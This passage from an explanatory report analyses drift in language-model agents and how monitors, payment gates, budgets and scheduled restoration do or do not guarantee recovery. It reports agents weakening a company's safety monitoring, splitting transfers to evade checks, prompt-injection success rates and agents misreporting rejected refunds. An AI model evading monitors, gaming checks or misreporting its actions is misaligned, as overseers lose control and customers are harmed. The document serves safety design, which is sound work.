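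A richer signal can restore detection. Fernandez compares the agent's recent mix of actions with the approved mix, and proves that this detects drift after a finite delay if the baseline stays frozen, the mix changes by no more than a fixed amount per step, and the estimate becomes accurate as data accumulate. In the experiments, detection took between 9 and 258 steps. The proof covers only detection, so recovery still requires something to correct the agent.

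Most signals overlap with drift but don't match it exactly. The detector in the earlier example missed 20% of drifted turns. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses three drifted turns in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. An operator could therefore guarantee a 99.2% chance of a flag within three drifted turns, but not the flag itself. A longer window would reduce the chance of missing every drifted turn in it, but not to zero.

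### After a correct alarm

Recovery after an alarm also requires that the intervention remove the cause, that somebody be able to repair the damage, and that the cause not return. Suppose the detector catches 95% of drifts in time, and each of these three requirements is met in 90% of the cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The agent and the shop then fully recover in 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69%, of cases, and a perfect detector would raise this only to 73%.

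The same intervention can succeed with one model and fail with another. Bhardwaj ran 12-turn financial-advice sessions in which the monitor responded to a soft violation by naming the broken rules and asking the model to try again. The reported recovery rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3.

Whether an agent recovers also depends on what caused the drift. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) injected several kinds of unwanted content into agents and tracked its influence over ten turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, injected preferences and instructions still affected every run at turn 10, while the influence of an injected persona fell from 90% of runs to 10%. Llama corrected false facts by itself, as did GPT-4o-mini, but two Qwen2.5-coder models kept repeating them. Each Llama result comes from only ten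 runs, so the percentages are rough, but the results are still evidence against any general claim that agents return to normal if left alone.

Asking an agent to reconsider was unreliable in the same study. Reflection in the same context reduced contamination by up to 45% on some models, had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and increased contamination by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4. Checking the answer in a separate context worked better, reducing contamination by 20% to 79%, but the median reduction was only 36.5%.

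A successful correction may not last, because the next compaction can drop the restored rule. The problem may also have spread to other agents. Wang found that contamination in a four-agent pipeline rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last.

### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

An operator could guarantee recovery if all of these assumptions held:

1. Every relevant drift changes the signal and triggers an alarm within m steps.
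2. The intervention removes the cause and restores acceptable behaviour within j more steps.
3. No new cause appears during that time.
4. Until the agent has returned, it takes only actions that somebody can reverse, and somebody does reverse the harmful ones.

Only the first assumption is about the detector. The first three together ensure that behaviour returns within m + j steps, and the fourth extends recovery to the outside world. If each holds only with some probability, given that the earlier ones hold, the product of those probabilities gives the overall guarantee.

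Bhardwaj derives a probabilistic guarantee from two of these quantities. Suppose the agent complies with its rules at each step with probability q, and the correction restores compliance in time with probability r. At any step, the chance of an uncorrected violation is (1 − q)(1 − r). The chance of at least one over T steps cannot exceed the sum of these chances, so:

P(every violation is followed by a timely return) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

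Bhardwaj's example uses q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, which gives a guarantee of 95%. Without corrections, the chance of 100 compliant steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The improvement comes almost entirely from the assumed recovery rate, r. The expected number of violations per session, T(1 − q), is 1, so the guarantee simplifies to r. Using the recovery rates measured for Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 would reduce the guarantee to 50% and 17%, respectively.

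Drift also makes the assumed value of q unreliable. If an agent loses a rule and its compliance falls to 0.5 per step, the formula gives 1 − 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = −1.5, so it provides no guarantee.

Recovery can be reliable when designers control the conditions. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) tested crash recovery in an automated system that trains and evaluates models. The system reached the correct scientific outcome in all 240 tests and reproduced the expected sequence of steps in 210. But the planner was deterministic, and the designers had listed the possible crash points in advance. A crash is also much easier to notice than a missing rule. Some recoveries repeated calls, and in the shop a repeated call could charge a customer twice even if the agent ended in the right state.

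A deployed language model agent rarely offers such control. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that contract bounds are meaningful only if the contracts remain stable in deployment. Inputs may move outside the range the operator certified, and a model's randomness may produce plans nobody has seen. The paper calls a quantitative robustness theorem for agent contracts an open problem.

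### What prompts cannot restore

A drift alarm often leads to a reminder in the prompt, but a reminder cannot change everything that may have drifted. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (March 2026) prove a limit on recovery through prompts. They study whether an agent keeps a stable identity, which they represent as a set of features of the model's scaffold, such as a rule in the context, an entry in memory or a switch that controls a tool.

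Let n be the number of features and F(s) the set of features active in state s. The distance between two states is the share of features that are active in one but not the other:

d(s, s′) = |F(s) △ F(s′)| / n

Here △ selects the features on which the two sets differ. Recovery after K corrective steps compares the remaining distance from the reference state with the distance before correction:

R_K = max(0, 1 − d(s_recovered, s_reference) / (d(s_drifted, s_reference) + ε))

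The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. R_K is 0 if the corrections bring no improvement and close to 1 if they restore every feature.

Let Δ be the set of features that drifted and P the set that prompts can change. The theorem states that:

R_K ≤ (|P ∩ Δ| + εn) / (|Δ| + εn)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Prompts cannot change features outside P, so every drifted feature outside P remains wrong. There are |Δ| − |P ∩ Δ| of these, and the remaining distance is at least (|Δ| − |P ∩ Δ|) / n.
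2. The distance before correction was |Δ| / n, because Δ contains exactly the features that differed from the reference.
3. Putting both distances into the definition gives R_K ≤ 1 − (|Δ| − |P ∩ Δ|) / (|Δ| + εn). Combining the terms gives the stated bound.

Suppose six features of the refund agent have drifted. The confirmation rule and the refund limit are missing from its context, and a reminder can restore both. A reminder cannot fix the other four, because it cannot delete the false note in long-term memory, replace the outdated policy in the document store, turn the payment tool's approval switch back on or restore the previous model version. With ε close to 0, recovery is at most 2/6, or one third. Sending more reminders cannot raise this limit, because the bound doesn't depend on how many are sent.

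The mathematics is simple because the result follows almost directly from the assumption that whatever prompts cannot change stays wrong. The argument is useful in practice because it requires the operator to list what has drifted and what each intervention can change. The measure gives all six features equal weight, although the approval switch may matter more than the other five together.

The bound limits recovery of the scaffold's state, but not necessarily of the agent's conduct. A strong reminder might make the agent ask for confirmation while the false note is still in memory, but the agent could act on the note again once the reminder disappears. Perrier and Bennett describe their theorems as structural constraints rather than empirical guarantees.

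An agent's account of its own correction can mislead. An agent may say that it never stores personal data while its memory module writes every conversation to disk. Asking about each rule separately can also give false reassurance. If one rule is in the context only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps, the agent can recall both within any two consecutive steps but never has both available for one decision. A recovery test should therefore include decisions that require several rules at once.

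### The evidence that drift settles down

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a more optimistic view. They argue that drift in long conversations levels off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders can lower the level at which it settles. At each turn, they compared a test model's probabilities for the next token, q_t(y), with those of a reference model, p_t(y), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

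D_t = Σ q_t(y) × log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

The divergence is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. GPT-4.1 was the reference, and the test models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B.

One experiment lasted eight turns. The models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while later instructions increasingly pushed them towards an informal style. They received reminders at turns 3 and 6. The other experiment used τ-bench's retail and airline conversations, which ran for up to about ten turns, with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. The tested models played the customers, so the results concern simulated users and not the agents serving them.

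Without reminders, divergence in the τ-bench conversations stayed within a fairly narrow range. The table gives averages over all turns. Another language model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each customer kept to its profile and goal.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Judge's score without reminders | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
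| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and improved the judge's scores more clearly. This is reasonable evidence that reminders help, but not that they lead to full recovery, since the average score was still below 3.5 out of 5. The paper also reports a second set of averages that puts Llama 3.1 8B at a divergence of 0.42 and a score of 4.1 without reminders. It doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

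To estimate where drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

A negative b means that high values tend to fall. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, the value at which the average change is zero.

| Model | Slope b without reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | Slope b with reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
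|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The paper describes a consistent downward shift and highlights the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the estimate for the 70B model rose.

The fitted slopes are weak evidence of a force that corrects drift, because random noise produces the same pattern. If someone rolls a die repeatedly and compares each roll with the change to the next one, the slope is about −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5. A six is usually followed by a lower number, even though the rolls are independent. The line explains about half of the variance in the changes. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and the 70B model were close to −1, and each line explained 49% of the variance.

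Short series make the problem worse. The paper's six rank correlations, one for each fit, are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven data points, so each line appears to be fitted to only the seven changes in an eight-turn series. Even if nothing pulls a series back, a line fitted to seven changes has an average slope of roughly −0.6. Noise around a constant level would still support the claim that drift didn't build up over those eight turns, but it wouldn't show that a model returns to that level after something has moved it away.

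The fitted equation also does not settle at its estimated balance point of 17.6. Settling requires a slope between −2 and 0, but b = −2.44, so each deviation from 17.6 changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn. A model that started 1 unit above 17.6 would be about 6 units below it after five turns.

### The bound in *Drift No More?*

Dongre and colleagues also give a formula for how far drift can stay from its equilibrium D*:

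|D_t − D*| ≤ λᵗ × |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

The initial deviation shrinks at every turn by a factor λ between 0 and 1. ε is the largest random disturbance per turn, and δ̄ is the average strength of the interventions. The researchers call the formula an interpretive bound, not a universal result.

The left side of the bound measures distance from the equilibrium, not from correct behaviour. If the refund agent settles at skipping confirmation for 30% of refunds, it can satisfy the bound while breaking the confirmation rule every day. Assuming that λ is below 1 also assumes that the agent returns to equilibrium, which is what an operator would want to prove.

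As written, the formula fails once the average intervention δ̄ exceeds the noise ε. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and an initial deviation of 4, the right side at turn 2 is 0.25 × 4 + (1 − 2)/0.5 = −1, but a distance cannot be negative. This gap is serious because the paper uses this case to argue that strong interventions lower the equilibrium.

The formula can be repaired if the intervention has the same strength δ at every turn. This lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), to D′. Drift at turn t is then within λᵗ × |D₀ − D′| + ε/(1 − λ) of D′. In the example, the equilibrium falls by 4, and drift eventually stays within 2 of the new value. Stronger interventions lower the equilibrium further but do not reduce the random variation around it. The experiments used two reminders in ten turns rather than a constant intervention, so even the repaired formula doesn't directly describe them.

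### A drift model with recovery built in

Bhardwaj's contracts come with a more detailed theorem about average drift. It uses the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that varies randomly while something pulls it towards an average:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the speed at which behaviour drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ is the size of the random disturbances dW. The correction grows with D and balances the natural drift when D = α/γ. According to the theorem, D eventually follows a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). After time t, the gap between the average value of D and this long-run mean is e^(−γt) times its initial size.

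With α = 0.1, γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, the mean is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The variance is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.22. An agent that starts at 0.85 would be at about 0.33 on average after five units of time.

The mathematics is standard, but the theorem assumes recovery instead of proving it. The term −γD makes drift fall whenever drift is high enough. If the correction doesn't address the cause of the drift, γ is 0 and average drift grows by α per unit of time without limit. The theorem doesn't show that a real monitor produces a positive γ.

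Bhardwaj and colleagues present γ > α as a design criterion because it keeps the long-run average score below 1. This is a very weak requirement, because the score cannot exceed 1. With the default weights, an agent that broke every rule but kept its usual mix of actions would score 0.6, well below that limit.

The score can also be high at times even when its average is low. Under the model, with the figures above, D is above 0.5 about 13% of the time. Starting from the mean, D takes about 6 units of time on average to first reach 0.5, and about 580 to reach 1. Given unlimited time, the modelled score crosses any level with probability 1. Under the same normal distribution, D is also below 0 about 13% of the time, although the real score can't be negative. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the model ignores this lower limit, and expects the error to be negligible for well-designed contracts.

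The experiments do not clearly support the model either. In the model, drift that starts below its long-run average rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off. But GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and rose to 0.169 by turn 12. The other three language models also drifted more in the second half of their sessions. The fitted curves explained 49% to 75% of the variance, and the highest score, 0.264, stayed below the alarm threshold. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift is bounded, but 12 turns are too few to distinguish a plateau from continued growth.

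In another experiment, Bhardwaj removed the recovery mechanism. The model predicts more drift without it, but average drift was the same to three decimal places for all four language models, and so was the number of soft violations. This may be partly because the monitor records scores before it attempts a correction, but corrections with a lasting effect should still have reduced violations at later turns. Bhardwaj also describes the sessions as independent, which makes such exact agreement surprising, so the comparison may not be a reliable test.

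### Fitting, testing and planning

The best defence of these models is that operators can fit them to their own agents and test the predictions. A useful test would deliberately move the agent away from its normal behaviour, for example by deleting a rule, and then compare its return with and without the intervention. It would use many sessions much longer than 12 turns and check the fitted model on sessions not used to fit it. If γ were clearly positive only with the intervention, the operator would have evidence of a correcting force.

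More data cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for estimates of how reliably several agents succeed together. In their example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common statistical model fits these figures exactly and predicts that all three succeed in 39.2% of cases, but the true figure could be as low as 33.0%. More data narrows the confidence interval around 39.2%, so a lower limit of 36%, for example, would seem cautious but could still be too high. A drift model could have the same problem if it fits ordinary sessions but has the wrong form for rare failures.

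Bounds on an average are still useful for planning. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and expects 0.4% to lack confirmation, it needs staff to review about four cases a day. If a score can't be negative, its average also limits how often it can be high. By Markov's inequality, a score that averages 0.25 is at or above 0.5 at most half the time. This doesn't require a normal distribution, but it also doesn't limit how long a single episode lasts.

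An operator who needs a guarantee about return can estimate the rate of return directly, without a drift equation. Suppose the shop deletes the confirmation rule in 60 independent test sessions, and the monitor and reminder restore correct behaviour within five turns every time. The lower limit on the true success rate is then about 95%, by the same calculation as for the 60 planted drifts. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend limiting any such certificate to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test. The shop's figure would cover a deleted confirmation rule, but not a false note in memory or the next version of the model.

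## Structural safeguards: what they guarantee and what they leave open

A structural safeguard is a limit or reset that the scaffold applies whether or not anyone has noticed drift. Some safeguards can guarantee things that no detector can, for example that the agent never pays a refund without a matching confirmation. But most of these guarantees cover only which actions take effect, not whether the agent returns to its intended behaviour. They also depend on the rules, records and access settings being correct.

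### A gate in front of the payment tool

The scaffold carries out every tool call, so it can check a call before running it. In the shop, such a gate could work like this:

1. When the agent quotes a refund, the scaffold shows the customer a button with the order, amount and payment method.
2. If the customer presses it, the scaffold stores those details as an unused confirmation.
3. When the agent calls the payment tool, the gate searches for an unused confirmation with the same details.
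4. If it finds one, it marks the confirmation as used and runs the payment. Otherwise it rejects the call and tells the agent that no matching confirmation exists.

In the earlier case, a compaction at step 400 removes the confirmation rule. At step 421 the agent tries to pay a refund without asking, and the gate rejects the call. The agent then asks the customer, who agrees, and the payment runs. At steps 430 and 440 the agent tries to refund two other customers without asking, and the gate rejects both calls. No customer receives an unconfirmed refund, but the agent still acts as if the rule did not exist.

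The gate blocks unconfirmed refunds but does not correct the agent's drift. The agent may still tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the gate has just rejected it, or neglect another rule that has no gate. The rejection message also reminds the agent of the rule, but the next compaction can delete that message. Because a monitor that counts unconfirmed refunds would report zero, the shop should count rejected calls instead. Three rejections in twenty steps are good evidence that something is wrong.

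A gate can enforce rules about what must never happen by blocking the first action that would break one. But no single action breaks a rule about what must eventually happen. If an agent must send a receipt after each refund, for example, an agent that hasn't sent one may still do so later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that handles both kinds of rule. It can reject every other action until the agent calls the required tool, and it lists unmet obligations when the session ends, but it can't make the agent act.

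Recovery requires the agent to eventually start behaving acceptably again. A gate that only blocks actions cannot guarantee this, however good its rules are.

### Rules and records kept outside the conversation

The simplest safeguard against losing a rule is to pin it, which means the scaffold adds the rule to every context it assembles, including the first one after a compaction. This guarantees that the rule's text is present at every model call. In Chen's experiments, the system message that protected policies from compaction was pinned this way.

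Pinning a rule does not guarantee that the model obeys it, because the rest of the context also influences what the model does. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which fits the decline that Gamage measured in some models.

The scaffold can also store the agent's goals, constraints and progress in a database and control them with a state machine, which is a fixed list of states and the permitted moves between them. A refund case might move from "order found" to "quoted", "confirmed" and "paid", with the payment tool available only in the "confirmed" state. Compaction can't change the stored state, and the agent can't skip a step.

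EMSA, a 2026 architecture described in *Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs*, takes this approach to an agent's identity, constraints, goals and level of abstraction. In tests on five models from four providers, all five ordinary agents abandoned their operating instructions when their identity was directly attacked, while all five EMSA agents kept them. EMSA raised the identity stability score by 0.096. Giving agents a longer context instead made their behaviour less continuous with every model. Five agents are a small sample, and the tests measured whether agents kept their identity and goals, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that handles payments.

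Stored state remains after a change of model, but it may no longer influence behaviour in the same way. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for this. The operator first repeats runs with the same model and stored state to measure ordinary variation, then switches only the model. If behaviour changes by more than the ordinary variation on any measured dimension, the stored state has not preserved the agent's behaviour. The shop's payment gate doesn't depend on the result, because it applies the same rule to any model.

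### Rules that are all present when the agent acts

An agent may need several rules for one decision. Perrier and Bennett distinguish rules that each appear somewhere in a stretch of steps from rules that are all active at the same step. A rule is active if it is present in a form that can influence the next model call. A rule stored only in long-term memory is not active until the scaffold retrieves it.

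In their example, an agent's name is active only at the first of three steps, its role only at the second and its constraint only at the third. The same pattern could affect three of the shop's refund rules:

| Step | Ask for confirmation | Pay no more than $100 | Pay only to the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Missing | Missing |
| 2 | Missing | Active | Missing |
| 3 | Missing | Missing | Active |

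Each rule is active at some point during the three steps, but they are never all active at once. If the agent pays at step 3, it may send $150 to the right card without asking.

Perrier and Bennett turn the distinction into two scores. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every rule is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share of windows in which all the rules are active at the same step. If the pattern in the table repeats, weak persistence over three-step windows is 1 and strong persistence is 0.

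A payment can be unsafe even with a strong score of 1, because all three rules could be active at step 1, when the agent greets the customer, and two could be missing at step 3, when it pays. The shop should therefore use a single-step window at each payment and log which rules were in the context then.

Retrieval can widen the gap between the two scores. Perrier and Bennett prove that it cannot lower weak persistence if it always finds the missing rules and displaces nothing. They also prove that it can lower strong persistence. Their example is an agent whose context starts with a compact block of all its rules. Long retrieved passages push part of the block out of the context or draw attention away from it. Suppose the shop's context holds 8,000 tokens, of which the rules take 150 and the conversation takes 7,000. A retrieved warranty policy of 1,500 tokens brings the total to 8,650, so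 the scaffold has to remove 650 tokens, which may include a rule.

Retrieval also selects text that resembles the current query, so a question about gift cards may bring up the rule on payment methods but not the one on confirmation. If each of the three rules has an independent 90% chance of being in the context at any step, there is a 99.7% chance that each rule appears at least once in three steps. The chance that all three are present when the agent makes the payment is only 73%.

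The proof shows that retrieval can have this effect but not how often it does, and Perrier and Bennett leave measurements to future work. They suggest remedies such as pinned blocks, stored variables that persist across turns, and a gate that prevents the agent from choosing an action unless the required rules are active. Pinning is limited by the space reserved for rules. If the scaffold reserves 200 tokens and each rule takes 50, five rules can never be active together. A gate that checks the payment itself avoids this problem for every rule it covers, because the program tests all of them each time.

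### Permissions and budgets

An agent without access to a bank transfer tool cannot make a transfer, whatever its context contains. Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, and budgets limit how much it can do. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case where a budget was missing. In late 2025, two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team noticed only when it received a bill for $47,000.

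In Ye and Tan's framework, a contract specifies which tools an agent may use, how many tokens and calls it may consume, and how long it may run. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens could give three helpers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000, and keep 10,000 in reserve.

Across 50 trials with three cooperating agents, the delegated budgets never broke this rule. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. The overrun did not break the rule because the rule limits how much an agent may allocate, not how much it consumes.

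The overrun was possible because providers report token counts only after a call finishes. An agent that has used 39,000 tokens may still start another call, and if that call takes 17,000, the total reaches 56,000. If the agent makes one call at a time, it can therefore exceed the budget by no more than the size of one call. A stricter scaffold would count the input tokens before each call, cap the output length, and refuse any call whose maximum size exceeds the remaining budget. A limit on money is easier to enforce exactly, because the scaffold can check the amount of a refund before paying it.

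Budgets may reduce performance. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, with either 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision or unlimited tokens and six rounds. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. A token budget also does little to prevent drift like the shop's, since an unconfirmed refund uses very few tokens.

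### Delayed actions and scheduled restoration

A delay can make an action reversible. If the shop holds every refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel any mistake they find in that time. In the earlier case without a gate, the alarm came at the third unconfirmed payment. With this delay, staff could still have cancelled all three if they had acted within 24 hours of the first. The guarantee holds only if detection and review take less time in total than the delay. The delay makes a fairly slow detector much more useful, but every honest customer waits a day longer for a refund.

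*MarkovSim* (2026), an agent system for engineering simulations, commits each step of a plan only after the step passes a check. The agent proposes operations for the step, and if they fail the check, it revises them and the check runs again. This works well for a simulation, where a discarded draft affects nobody, but not for actions that take effect at once.

Scheduled restoration replaces the agent's changeable parts at fixed times, even if nothing seems wrong. Every night, the shop's scaffold could clear the context and restore the long-term memory, prompts and tool settings from a read-only copy that staff have approved. An unwanted change to any of these parts could then last at most a day. Unlike a reminder, restoration also removes false notes from memory. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends versioning prompts, tools, knowledge and policies together and rolling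 them back as a unit, which prevents an old prompt from running with a newer, incompatible tool.

Restoration must not overwrite the records of open cases, payments and used confirmations, so these belong in a separate store. If a confirmation was used after the copy was made, restoring the copy would mark it as unused and the agent could use it again, as happened with the approval codes that Zheng and colleagues tested. Scheduled restoration also can't fix a cause of drift outside the restored parts, such as an injected instruction on a supplier's webpage.

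There is little direct evidence for scheduled restoration. Rath simulated resets that cleared agents' context and restarted them from their original prompts. But low stability scores triggered those resets, and the same intervention sent work to more stable agents, so the results don't isolate the effect of a fixed schedule.

Safeguards can be stronger in combination. Suppose the shop also limits refunds to $2,000 a day, and a false note leads the agent to pay refunds that the gate wrongly accepts. The nightly restoration removes the note, so the shop loses at most $2,000 even if the drift goes undetected, provided the note does not come back.

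### What tests of rule checks found

ContrAgent offers the most detailed evidence on gates. Its rules, which Xiao and colleagues call temporal contracts, can refer to earlier actions as well as the current one. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that a policy service is working, and a guarantee about the agent's actions. At each event, a program checks whether the session so far is compatible with the contract. In one example, a contract requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the program rejects the call before any money moves.

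Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. The tasks include both requests that the written procedure permits and requests that it forbids. The agent ran on gemini-2.5-flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
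| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt and using the second model both made the agent safer, but they also blocked many permitted requests. ContrAgent avoided nearly all of this blocking and added only 0.135 seconds to a typical task. Its advantage was largest for long procedures. When a task had ten or more constraints, agents with the procedure in the prompt completed 18% of permitted requests.

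Safety also depended less on the model with ContrAgent than with the prompt. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the share of permitted tasks that ContrAgent's agents completed fell from 90% to 68%. This is to be expected of a gate, which can block a weak or drifted agent's forbidden actions but can't make the agent better at permitted tasks.

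The live result probably overstates how much the contracts cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, the contracts flagged 75% of them. The contracts flagged 55% of 95 such runs by gemini-2.5-flash. Perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded would have raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts.

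In recorded runs of 22 models on the AgentDojo benchmark, ContrAgent also cut the share of successful prompt injection attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts blocked an action if its target came from a tool's output and was neither named by the user nor required by the task. They identified legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator wouldn't have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent or change its written reply. The others used tool calls in which every value was legitimate.

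### Whether limits should loosen again automatically

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that a system should never automatically lift a restriction on an agent in response to a violation. In their design, an automatic controller may tighten a threshold, leave it unchanged or stop the agent, but only a person may reverse the controller's restrictions.

Their main argument is that an attacker could exploit automatic loosening of the threshold. The design measures how far an agent is from its drift limit as (τ − D)/τ, where D is the measured divergence and τ is the threshold. With D = 0.08 and τ = 0.085, the margin is 0.06, so the agent is close to its limit. If an attacker can cause the system to raise τ to 0.16, the margin becomes 0.5 and the agent appears much safer, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

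They add that the two possible errors differ in severity. If the system wrongly blocks a refund, staff can pay it the next day, but money that has gone to a thief may be lost for good. This argument is persuasive for payments but weaker where waiting also does harm, as when an agent holds back an urgent fraud warning.

Bhardwaj makes recovery rules part of an agent's contract, alongside its preconditions, permanent requirements and limits on action. Bhardwaj includes them because language models make occasional mistakes even when they work well. If every mistake stopped the agent until a person intervened, most long sessions would fail, often over something as minor as an informal tone. The contract allows automatic recovery, but only from soft violations. In the tests, agents obeyed the hard rules in 88% to 100% of cases, while recovery from soft violations varied much more between models.

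The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Marín and Chaudhary reject recovery because they take it to mean loosening a threshold. But the retries that Bhardwaj tested leave every limit in place, so a system that only tightens its limits could use them too. Bhardwaj's drift theorem likewise requires a force that corrects the agent, not a looser standard.

The main difficulty is that the controller can restrict the agent too much. Suppose it lowers the shop's $500 refund limit by 10% after every alarm. After 20 false alarms the limit is about $61, and the agent can no longer handle ordinary returns. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their controller can't correct this. They suggest either human review or a slow algorithm that learns better thresholds from confirmed outcomes. Because the algorithm can also loosen a threshold, an attacker who could influence those outcomes might exploit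 it too, though more slowly.

Marín and Chaudhary call the tighten-only rule the weakest theoretical link in their framework, because it blocks one known attack without limiting what other attacks could achieve. They also report no measurements of how the system performs. For the shop, a reasonable compromise is to let the scaffold restore text automatically but have staff restore powers. The scaffold could put a missing rule back into the context at once, while staff would turn a suspended payment tool back on only after the agent had passed the recovery tests.

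### How the guarantees fail

A gate enforces the rule that somebody wrote, which may differ from the rule they meant. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for allowing a refund only after a policy check. With "confirmation" in place of the policy check, it reads:

(no refund until a confirmation) or (no refund at all)

This works if each session has one customer and one refund. If the agent serves Ahmed and then Baker in the same session, Ahmed's "yes" permanently satisfies the formula, and the agent can pay Baker without asking. The shop's gate avoids this by matching each confirmation to an order, amount and payment method and using it only once. Other rules are hard to include. For another benchmark, τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 policy rules but left out those that depend on facts in the shop's or airline's database.

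Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. Marín and Chaudhary describe an attacker who attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, because transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval. Each transfer passes the individual check, and the drift score after four of them is 0.002 bits, against a threshold of 0.085. A separate sequence rule checks for three or more such transfers that together exceed the limit. In the worked example, it blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has been sent, although the rule's conditions, as printed, are already met at the third.

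A single permitted action can be wrong as well. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that a refund within an agent's authorised limit may still need the customer's consent or a manager's approval. Their framework, AgentBound, adds a check between authorisation and execution. The check combines the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does, and applies the strictest verdict. A manager's approval can satisfy the owner's rules, but it can't raise the authorised limit. AgentBound can catch a permitted but wrong action only where the owner has written the relevant rule.

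Even a correct rule gives wrong results when its inputs are wrong. Suppose the gate looks up a customer in a fraud database and the request times out. If the program treats the missing reply as "no fraud found", the refund goes through. Song recommends recording whether a lookup found a value, found nothing, failed or returned outdated information. If a required value is missing, the agent should decline to act or pass the case to a person. The confirmation record can also be wrong. A program that searches the conversation for "yes" may treat a customer's answer to "Did the parcel arrive?" as confirmation, so the shop's gate uses a button instead.

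Restoring from a fixed copy also restores any mistakes in the copy. If the false note about regular customers was already in memory when staff approved the copy, the scaffold reinstates it every night. The scaffold also deletes any correction staff made during the day. The shop should run its fixed test tasks on the copy before approving it, and update the copy whenever it makes an intended change.

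Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. On τ²-bench, the policies forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that otherwise ended correctly. A gate enforcing it would have interrupted nearly all of those runs, even though the violations had not changed their outcome. Before enforcing a rule, an operator can replay recorded sessions and count how many successful ones it would have stopped.

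Finally, a safeguard offers little protection if the agent can change it. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The shop's gate would fail in the same way if the agent could edit the rule file, write its own confirmations or reach the payment service directly. Only the gate should therefore hold payment credentials, and the agent's account should not be able to write to the rules, confirmations or logs. Kaul and colleagues list similar assumptions for AgentBound, including that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that every check finishes before the action starts.

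### Detectors and safeguards compared

The properties in the table hold only under the assumptions beside them.

| Mechanism | Property secured | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
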